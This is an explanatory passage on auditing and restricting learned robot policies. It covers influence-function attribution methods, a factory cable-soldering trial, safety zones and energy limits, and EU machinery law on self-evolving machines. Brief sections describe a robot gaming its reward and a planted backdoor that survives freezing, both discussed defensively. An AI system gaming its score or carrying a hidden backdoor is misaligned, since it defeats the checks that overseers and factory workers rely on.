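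Weak points vary between models. *ΔWAM* reports 96.2% success when the arm started in a different pose, while a model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) had a success rate of 60.8% under the same kind of change and 80.0% overall. Engineers therefore can't assume that one policy's test results apply to another, and should repeat the tests after retraining. *RoboSeed* also warns that comparing scores across kinds of change does not establish causes, because some changes are harder than others.

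Replacing the joint readings with zeros to hide them gives the policy a combination of inputs that was absent from its training, and the zeros may even describe a real pose. If the robot then fails, the strange input might be the cause, which would reveal little about normal behaviour. Substituting readings from another recorded attempt keeps the values realistic, but they may still contradict the camera picture.

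The alternative is to retrain the policy without the readings, as Zhao and colleagues did in the table-height experiment. Across their real-robot tasks, average success at new heights rose from 0% to 85%, and at new horizontal positions from 6% to 64%. These results show what a policy can do without the readings, but they are only indirect evidence of how much the existing policy uses them, because the retrained policy is a different one.

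The timing of the test matters too. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) explains that joint readings are more useful while a robot continues a movement than at other stages of a task. It also argues that training favours these readings because they are a more concise signal than images. An engineer could hide the connector arm's joint readings separately during the approach, the contact and the press. An average over the whole attempt might conceal an effect that occurs in only one of these stages.

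### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

If the tray test shows that the arm uses colour, the engineer will want to know which recordings taught it to. The direct method is to remove one recording, retrain the arm and see what changes, but testing a thousand recordings this way takes a thousand training runs.

*Influence functions* estimate the answer from a single trained policy. Let θ be the policy's parameters, *z* a training example, and ℓ(z, θ) the policy's error on that example. Let *f* be the behaviour of interest, expressed as a number that changes smoothly with θ. If the example gets slightly more weight in training, *f* changes at the rate

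influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ).

Here ∇ℓ lists how the error on the example *z* changes as each parameter changes, and ∇f does the same for the behaviour. H is the table of second derivatives of the average training error, and it describes how quickly that error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, adjusts one of the two lists. The superscript T means that the lists are then multiplied entry by entry and the products added up. With *n* examples, removing *z* should change *f* by about −1/n times its influence.

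Suppose a policy has one parameter, a pressing force, which the arm learns by averaging four demonstrations of 38, 40, 42 and 60 newtons to get 45. If the error is half the squared difference, H is 1 and the slope for the last demonstration is 45 − 60 = −15. That demonstration's influence on the force is then +15, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower the force by 15/4 = 3.75 newtons. The force actually falls by 5 newtons, from 45 to 40. With 100 demonstrations, the estimate would be 1% too small.

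Influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if it were retrained without a given example, can be unreliable for neural networks. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which tested them on image classifiers, lists two assumptions: that training has reached the lowest possible average error, and that this error is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the parameters. The paper found that the estimates matched retraining well even for a small neural network that broke these assumptions. But *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that the estimates are often a poor match for retraining in neural networks.

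The 2022 paper found a much closer match to a different quantity, which is roughly how the trained network would change if it adjusted to a new weight on one example while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, also reports that the original form performs poorly in practice, partly because real networks seldom reach a true minimum. An influence score is therefore a reason to examine a recording, but confirming the recording's effect still requires retraining.

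### Finding the white background

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, adapted influence functions to robots that learn by imitation. A robot's success depends on a whole series of movements and on how the world responds, so it has no simple slope to put into the formula. They let the trained policy make *m* attempts and gave each attempt τ a result R(τ) of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The score of a demonstration ξ is then

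(1/m) · Σ_τ [R(τ)/H_steps] · Σ Σ influence of each step in ξ on each movement in τ,

where H_steps is the number of steps in an attempt. The influence term measures how far a demonstrated step made the robot's movement more likely. A demonstration that encouraged the movements in successful attempts gets a high score, and one that encouraged the movements in failed attempts gets a low one.

One of the tasks resembled the tray problem. A real arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations showed both methods equally often, but each usually appeared with its own background colour. When the researchers tested the arm against a white background, which had mostly appeared with horizontal pulls, it often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. The arm succeeded 44% of the time.

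*CUPID* gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. After retraining on the higher-scoring demonstrations, the arm succeeded 84% of the time. Each figure comes from only 25 attempts, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A rival method, which looked for differences between successful and failed attempts, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book because it was present in them, although the background was the actual cause.

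In a second task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. The demonstrators slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up in the rest. When the researchers secretly changed the bin's weight distribution, sliding stopped working and the arm failed every time. Retraining on data chosen by *CUPID* raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%. In a third task, tying a rope in a figure of eight, the average gain was 38 percentage points. In one of three simulated tasks, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

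The method needs fresh attempts at each task as well as stored data. The team used 25 attempts for each real task and 100 for each simulated one, and computing the scores took about as much processing as training the policy. The scores also ignore interactions between demonstrations, so two near-identical recordings may each look unimportant because removing one leaves the other.

*CUPID* ranks demonstrations but does not identify the cue they share. Agia and colleagues had arranged the backgrounds themselves, so they knew what to look for. In the connector cell, the lowest-ranked recordings might all contain blue trays, but they might also come from the same supplier, operator and week. Lineage records would reveal these overlaps, and a new intervention test could separate the factors' effects.

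### Larger models and planted faults

Agia and colleagues' policies were small by current standards, with about 24 million parameters. A full H would still have 576 trillion entries, so the team used a compressed approximation. Vision-language-action models can have billions of parameters. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation practical for one of these models by compressing the slopes layer by layer and keeping only the most important directions in H. This cut the computing time for 50 simulated tasks from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26.

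*ATHENA* was also tested on six real-robot tasks, with 25 attempts at each. A model trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, and one trained on the two thirds that *ATHENA* selected succeeded 68% of the time. That eight-point gain could be due to chance. Success rates were clearly lower with a random two thirds (50%) and with a selection based on expert-defined quality (47.3%). A demonstration that looks good to an expert may therefore not help the robot. The method covers only the final stage of training, so it cannot trace a behaviour back to the data used for pretraining.

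A factory can check an attribution method by planting faulty demonstrations in the training data. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, did this with small simulated controllers, including ones for a heating system and a chemical reactor. They measured how often each method ranked a faulty demonstration as more suspect than a normal one, where guessing would score 0.5. When 10% of the heating demonstrations were faulty, ordinary influence functions scored 0.50, and a version adapted to account for safety limits and the growth of early errors scored 0.92.

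Across 24 combinations of task and fault rate, the adapted version did better in 18 and worse in four, with two ties. Each comparison used only three training runs, and some results varied widely between runs. An engineer at the connector cell could test the method by planting ten recordings of deliberately crooked presses in a copy of the dataset. If the method failed to find them, the engineer would have little reason to trust its ranking of the other recordings.

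To test a suspicion, the engineer could retrain the arm without the lowest-ranked recordings and repeat the tray test. Training a second arm with the same number of recordings removed at random would show whether any change came from removing those particular recordings or just from using less data.

### What an accident report would need

After an accident, investigators have to work backwards from the harm. Afroze and colleagues date the first recorded death caused by an industrial robot to 1979 and mention several deaths and injuries since, but they do not link any of them to what a robot had learned. They list how to detect anomalies in robot training data as an open question. It is unclear how many robot accidents have involved learned behaviour, and ordinary accident records may not be enough to find out.

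Suppose the connector arm has learned to start its second press early when the tray is blue, and this early press crushes a technician's finger. An accurate report could name the machine, describe the injury and state that the arm moved sooner than the technician expected. That report would also fit a faulty sensor or a programming mistake. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need the exact policy that was running, the sensor readings from the moments before the movement, and the history of the training data.

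By the time investigators examine a robot, further training may have replaced the policy that caused the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' shelf-stocking robots received new parameters every 50 training steps, so a factory with a similar system would have to save each version it used. With a saved copy, investigators could replay the camera pictures with the tray recoloured grey and see whether the early press disappeared. Without one, they might replace a sensor, find that the retrained arm now behaved normally, and record a hardware fault. Finding no cases of learned behaviour in accident databases would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred.

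## How designers restrict what a robot learns from and what it may do

Saved policies and data records help investigators after the connector arm has hurt someone, but designers can also act beforehand. They can restrict which data can change the policy, which makes the arm less likely to learn the early press. They can also restrict the arm's movements regardless of the policy's output, so that an early press is too slow or too weak to crush a finger. A factory usually needs both kinds of restriction, because controlling new data more tightly does not change what the arm has already learned, and an arm can do bad work without exceeding any limit on its movement.

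In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried several such restrictions on a working line that makes electric motors. The researchers all work for Neuromeka, the Korean robot company that runs the factory. The argument for approved data lists and staged updates is based mostly on reasoning from known failures. The connector-cell figures below are invented.

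### Withholding and randomising inputs

A policy cannot use a cue that is missing from its input, so designers can crop or mask camera images to limit what it learns from. Neuromeka's robot pushes three cables into holes in a circuit board, with a clearance of 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres, and solders them. A small network first finds the holes in the pictures from two cameras. The insertion policy receives only a 60-by-60-pixel crop around the target hole from each camera, the hole's coordinates, and the arm's position relative to its starting point. When the robot picks up a motor, software blacks out everything in the picture except that motor.

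Cropping the pictures a policy receives is a defence against shortcuts. A policy that received the full pictures was easily distracted by cables the robot had soldered earlier. In 150 trials of each task, the system with cropped pictures succeeded more than 99% of the time, better than both the full-picture policy and a fine-tuned vision-language-action model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of cropping, because the cropped-picture policy also received the hole's coordinates from a network trained on nine minutes of extra data.

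Cropping can also remove information the robot needs. The cropped pictures did not reliably show when a cable was stuck, so the team put a force sensor under the motor. If the reading gets too high, the robot pulls the cable back a few millimetres and tries again. The software that selects the relevant part of the picture can also fail. An early motor detector missed motors when the lighting changed or the circuit board reflected light. Cropping also doesn't remove misleading cues inside the selected area. In the connector cell, a tight crop would remove most of the tray, but blue plastic might still tint the light on a shiny connector.

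A milder option is to hide an input for only part of training, as the BEHAVIOR Challenge team did with joint positions. Designers can also keep a cue but stop it from predicting the answer. If software recolours the trays at random in the training pictures, colour no longer predicts which sockets are tight. Tray shape might still predict this, so the software has to randomise every cue that carries the same information.

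Removing a shortcut makes a robot less accurate while the shortcut still works. On the old supplier's boards, an arm without access to tray colour would make about five times as many wrong decisions as one with it, and the factory would see no benefit until the trays changed. A production manager could reasonably ask why the arm described as safer makes more mistakes.

### Controlling what enters the training data

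Designers can give the training program a list of approved sources and have it reject all other data. For the connector arm, the list might contain the overhead camera, the force sensor, the first test result for each board and demonstrations by four trained operators. It would exclude retests, later edits to the production database and recordings of unknown origin. Such a list would have prevented the retest in the earlier example from rewarding a crooked press. It also makes tampering harder, because an attacker would have to get into an approved source.

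The list leaves the robot with less data to learn from, and the rejected records may differ from the accepted ones. If the program accepts only attempts with a test result, it drops the record of every jammed board that an operator removed before the test, which causes the same bias as deleting interrupted attempts. A better rule would keep every attempt and record why some have no result.

Even a perfect list of approved sources controls only which sources can add data, not what the data contain. For example, the overhead camera is an approved source, but its footage also includes the operator's hands.

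### Keeping the score out of the robot's reach

A robot can hack its reward only if it can raise its score without doing the task, and designers can block some of the ways of doing so. They can give the test station its own sensors and a standard that never adjusts itself, and they can deny the arm's software permission to write to the production database. Every path from the arm's decision to the reward in the cell's causal diagram should then run through the final fit of the connector. The re-rendered reward in the drawer experiment worked similarly, by hiding the movement of irrelevant objects from the reward model.

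Neuromeka's robot uses a single network to compute both the next movement and the probability that the cable is fully in, and the line moves on when that probability passes 0.95. To train the network to estimate this probability, software labelled the last 0.4 seconds of each demonstration as a success. The first version often failed to detect completed insertions, so the team added recordings in which the tool stayed in its final position.

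The opposite error occurred twice during the factory trial. The tip of a cable caught on the edge of the hole, and the cable bent until it snapped into the hole and vibrated. It was fully inserted for a moment, which was enough to end the step, but then settled only partway in. The robot was not learning from the signal that ended the step, so the damage was limited to two bad joints. If that signal had served as a reward, training could have reinforced bending a cable until it snapped into the hole.

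Kim and colleagues later changed the software so that the success signal has to last for half a second. In tests where they provoked the fault, the new version handled it every time. A similar check, which reuses the insertion detector, caught only 78% of failed solder joints. The factory's ordinary quality control is slower but independent of the robot's own checks. It involves hanging a 2.5-kilogram weight from the soldered cables for a minute and measuring the electrical resistance between each pair.

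A score cannot be completely separated from the robot, because it has to depend on the robot's work to be useful. A well-protected test can also measure the wrong thing. If it passes a half-seated connector, protecting the result from interference leaves the error in place.

### Freezing the policy

Freezing the policy prevents anything that happens during production from changing the arm's parameters. The arm learns nothing from a fire drill or a tired operator's late stop, so it does not need safe interruptibility at this stage. In feedback loops between the arm and the inspection camera, only the camera can still adapt.

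Freezing a policy also makes testing more informative. If a frozen policy makes 3,000 presses without a fault, its true fault rate is below 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, provided conditions stay the same. A policy that changes every few minutes never makes 3,000 presses in one version, so its record is an average over many versions, most of which have since been replaced.

A robot whose learning is frozen cannot adjust to a worn gripper or a new supplier's parts, and that ability to adjust is much of the reason for buying a robot that learns. Neuromeka's robot managed without it, at least for the five hours of the factory trial. It learned each task from less than 20 minutes of recordings, and the paper describes no learning during the production run. The team had tried reinforcement learning on the real robot during development, but dropped it because the policy often settled on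 poor solutions and the practice kept breaking soldering-iron tips and cable ends.

A more serious objection is that freezing the parameters preserves whatever the robot has already learned, including any planted backdoor. If the arm trained only on boards in the old trays, it keeps the tray-colour rule and can no longer learn from failures that might have corrected it. Freezing is therefore a poor substitute for an audit, though it is sensible after one.

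A robot with frozen parameters can still change its behaviour if other software keeps updating a camera calibration, a running average or a prompt. When Guo and colleagues put examples of human takeovers into the prompt of GPT-6 Astra, its success rate rose although its parameters had not changed. A factory has to freeze these other settings as well, or treat each change to them as an update.

### Releasing an update

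Many factories will want to update a robot arm's policy without letting the arm learn continuously. They can retrain the policy away from the line and release a new version only after testing it.

For the connector arm, the engineers would first give the candidate policy a version number and repeat a fixed set of tests, including old boards in new trays. The candidate could then run alongside the current policy for a few days, receiving the live camera pictures and proposing movements while the current policy still moved the arm. Engineers would examine the boards on which the two disagreed. One cell would then use the new version for a shift before the others did, and the old version would stay on the computer so that an operator could restore it within minutes.

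This takes time, mostly because serious faults are rare. Suppose the current version spoils 1% of boards and the candidate 2%. The engineers would need about 2,300 presses with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten seconds a press, that is more than six hours per version. Robots that update as often as Wang and colleagues' shelf-stockers could not complete a test of this size between updates.

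Performance can also decline gradually over a series of updates, even if every update passes. If the rule allows each version to score half a point lower than the one before, ten updates can lower the score by five points. Comparing every candidate with the same early version avoids this.

Going back to an old version restores only the policy's parameters. Customers may already have faulty boards made by the newer version. That version's attempts are also still in the training data, so the next candidate can learn the same fault unless someone excludes them. The old policy may no longer suit the line if a technician has since fitted a new gripper.

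### A scripted line with learned parts

Restricting the data a robot learns from reduces the chance of a bad policy. Neuromeka's engineers also limited what a bad policy could do by giving learned software only a small part of the job.

An ordinary program controls the order of steps such as placing the motor, inserting a cable and soldering it. When a movement is always the same, the robot repeats what an engineer taught it. The robot uses learned controllers only to pick up motors that lie at random angles, insert the flexible cables and guide the soldering iron. The insertion and soldering controllers can move the tool in three directions but cannot tilt or turn it. If an insertion takes too long, the program ends it, and the robot throws the cable away and fetches another.

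A learned mistake therefore stays within one step. The insertion policy may push a cable against the edge of a hole, but it cannot skip the soldering or swing the arm across the cell. This approach requires engineering effort, and the system took more than a year to develop. It also depends on engineers being able to divide the job into steps with a clear beginning and end.

The trial took place at Neuromeka's factory in Pohang, on a step that workers had previously done by hand. The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, excluding three stoppages, one for a solder jam and two because the operator had forgotten to load cables. Excluding pauses for people, each motor took 159 seconds on average, compared with 141 seconds for an experienced worker. But the worker was free to run another machine and inspect finished motors. The team estimates that this stage of production would take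 160 to 176 seconds per motor instead of 319, which would raise the output of the whole line by about 5%.

The paper's abstract reports a 99.4% pass rate on product-level tests, calculated per operation rather than per motor. The robot inserted and soldered 324 cables, three for each motor, and 322 of them held. Both failures involved a black cable, and each motor has only one, so two motors were faulty and 106 of 108, or 98.1%, were right the first time. Operators found both bad joints during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

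This result is impressive for a fiddly manual job with so little training data. But it comes from a single run, shorter than a normal shift, by the company that makes the robot. With only two failures, the true failure rate per cable could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.2%, and the trial does not show how the robot would handle next month's cables.

### Slowing down near people

The robot worked without a fence, and people regularly walked up to load parts. A laser scanner in one corner measured the surroundings. Software divided the space into cubes 5 centimetres wide, and a neural network estimated ten times a second which cubes contained something other than the robot. If more than 0.1% of the space around the arms was occupied, the robot stopped. If the network detected something only in an outer zone, which reached 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, the robot slowed to 70% of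 its normal speed.

Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so slowing to 70% of the original speed roughly halves it. Kim and colleagues calculated a maximum of 0.295 joules for the more energetic of the two arms at the reduced speed and compared this with limits from a published safety framework.

| Part of the body | Limit | Robot's energy as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 1.60 J | 18% |
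| Upper arm | 1.50 J | 20% |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | 23% |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 60% |
| Face | 0.11 J | 268% |

The team considers a blow to the face unlikely because the robot's tools stay between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor. That assumption may not hold when a worker bends down to pick up a dropped cable. Slowing the robot to 43% of normal speed would meet the limit for the face too, since (0.43/0.70)² × 0.295 is about 0.11. The calculation covers only blunt contact with a body part that is free to move away, so it leaves out a hand trapped against the table and the heat of a soldering iron.

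In another version, the stop zone changes size as the robot moves. The required distance comes from a formula based on ISO/TS 15066, an international technical specification for robots that share space with people:

S = H + R + M.

H is how far the person can walk while the system reacts and the robot stops. R is how far the robot travels during the same period, and M covers a safety margin and errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and M is 0.2 metres. If the robot moves at 0.5 metres a second and brakes evenly to a stop in 0.2 seconds, H is 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 metres and R is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 metres, so S is 0.78 metres. At half that speed, the robot stops in half the time and S falls to about 0.56 metres.

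Safety measures of this kind slow production. The team replayed recordings from the production of ten motors with workers nearby. Production took 9% longer with the fixed zones and 11% longer with the changing zones. It took 23% longer with a simpler rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of the table.

The safety monitor is also a learned system, so restrictions on its training data matter too. A version trained only in simulation, with moving boxes in place of people, tended to report obstacles that weren't there when it was run on real scanner data. The team then recorded less than eight minutes of data from the working cell with nobody present, and labelled all of the space as free of obstacles. They trained the final version on equal shares of simulated and real data, and it learned to ignore cables and tubing. If somebody had walked through the cell during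 the recording, the same label would have trained the monitor to ignore a person. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype and have not had it certified.

### Why a safe arm can still make bad boards

Limits on force, speed and workspace apply to the quantities that injure people, but the quality of a product usually depends on much smaller differences within those limits. In the connector cell, a tilted press reaches 40 newtons at the same speed and in almost the same place as a straight one. A press that is too light is safer for the operator's fingers than a correct one. Both of Neuromeka's bad joints came from ordinary insertion movements that would have put a person nearby in no more danger than usual.

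The limits do not prevent every injury either. A force of 40 newtons spread over a square centimetre of skin produces a pressure of 0.4 newtons per square millimetre. The same force applied through a connector edge with an area of 2 square millimetres produces 20 newtons per square millimetre. Engineers have to choose limits for the part the robot is holding as well as for the robot, and they still need an independent test of the product.

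### What EU law will require

From 20 January 2027, machines in the European Union come under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. The summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* gives 14 January, a date the EU later corrected. The new law replaces a 2006 directive and treats a factory that builds a robot cell for its own use as the cell's manufacturer.

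Two categories in Part A of the EU Machinery Regulation's first annex concern learning. They cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. Both categories apply only if the system performs a safety function, meaning that it reduces a risk and that its failure could increase that risk. As the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm, the manufacturer cannot certify these systems alone and must involve a notified body, an independent organisation officially approved to assess products.

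A learning system that decides when the connector arm must stop for a person would need this outside assessment, but the arm's pressing policy would not need it just because it learns.

Annex III sets out the safety requirements for the machines themselves. The right-hand column of the table is an interpretation for the connector cell.

| Requirement | What it could mean in the connector cell |
|---|---|
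| The risk assessment covers hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and arise from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour | The manufacturer considers whether the arm might learn to press faster or start earlier |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine learns | Training cannot raise the force limit |
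| A self-evolving machine stays within its defined task and movement space | The arm cannot reach over the next conveyor, whatever its policy proposes |
| It is possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine to keep it safe | Staff can stop the learning and restore a safe version |
| A self-evolving machine can record data on the decisions of its safety software, and the data last for a year | The records show why the person detector did not stop the arm |
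| The machine can log interventions and each version of its safety software for five years after the upload | Investigators can find out which detector was running |
| The manufacturer identifies and protects software and data that are critical for safety | Nobody can quietly replace the detector's parameters |

These duties would have only partly helped the accident investigators in the earlier example. The recording duties concern safety software, so they may not cover the policy that caused the early press. They also do not require a history of the training data. The logs serve only to prove to an authority that the machine complies with the rules, after the authority gives reasons for its request. Annex III protects health and safety, so a robot that learns to make poor but harmless connections does not violate it.

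Updates can shift legal responsibility. The manufacturer's risk assessment should already cover the software changes it foresees. If someone else makes an unforeseen change that creates a hazard or increases a risk, it may legally count as a *substantial modification*, but only if it makes certain new protective measures necessary, such as a guard that requires alterations to the safety controls. Whoever made the change must then have the machine's conformity reassessed. This could apply to a factory that retrains a bought robot on its own data.

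### The 2026 amendment and the missing standards

A robot with learned safety software would also have had to meet the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July, the Council of the EU (2026) published the adopted text of an amending law that removed most of this overlap by moving machinery to a part of the AI Act where those requirements do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028. These should eventually include rules on the quality of training data, which Annex III does not yet directly cover.

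EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. A harmonised standard turns general legal duties into technical detail, and a manufacturer that follows one can presume that its product complies with the duties it covers. Until such standards exist for AI, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards where these are available. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that risk assessments must meanwhile follow current technical standards and take account of the state of science.

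Current standards are of limited help with learning. The parts of ISO/TS 15066 that Neuromeka used set distances, speeds and contact limits, which apply equally to a scripted robot. A new edition of ISO 10218, the general safety standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025, but a standard gives a presumption of compliance only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal for this purpose.

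CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission in January to postpone the duties on protection against corruption and on version logs. It argued that the wording was unclear and that the relevant standards would not be ready until late in the year. The July amendment left both duties and their start date unchanged.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

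The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stopped learning before delivery. Neuromeka's safety monitor would be a good test case because it finished training before it was used to slow a robot near people.

Under the narrow reading, frozen models do not count as self-evolving. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Union text, exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the special rules on outside assessment. A frozen network fits that description. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* also treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, there would be little reason for the law to mention both.

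Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, defends the broad reading, arguing that the law concerns a system's capacity to adapt through training, so even a frozen reinforcement-learning model counts. The recitals offer some support for this. To be excluded, software must also be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which is a strange description of a neural network. The recitals' reasons for outside assessment also include dependence on data and opacity, and freezing a model removes neither.

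Intertek stands to gain work from the broad reading, but its argument is reasonable, because a frozen detector that has learned to overlook people in blue overalls will do so every time. On balance, the narrow reading fits the wording better, although the broad one is closer to the purpose. Periodic retraining makes the question harder, because each version is frozen but the product keeps changing.

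Official guidance has not settled the matter. Boy writes in the abstract of an article on the Regulation that the EU's approach to innovative technologies "leaves room for confusion". The Commission has released the first chapters of its own guide, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, but in October 2026 the editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding.

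The dispute may matter less for systems that detect people, because Part B of the same annex already lists protective devices that detect the presence of persons. A manufacturer can certify these devices itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, according to the Machinery Expert Group's minutes, it needs a notified body. No harmonised standard on AI is available, so a learned person detector will probably need outside assessment under either reading. The choice of reading will matter more once such standards exist, and for learned safety functions that Part B does not list.
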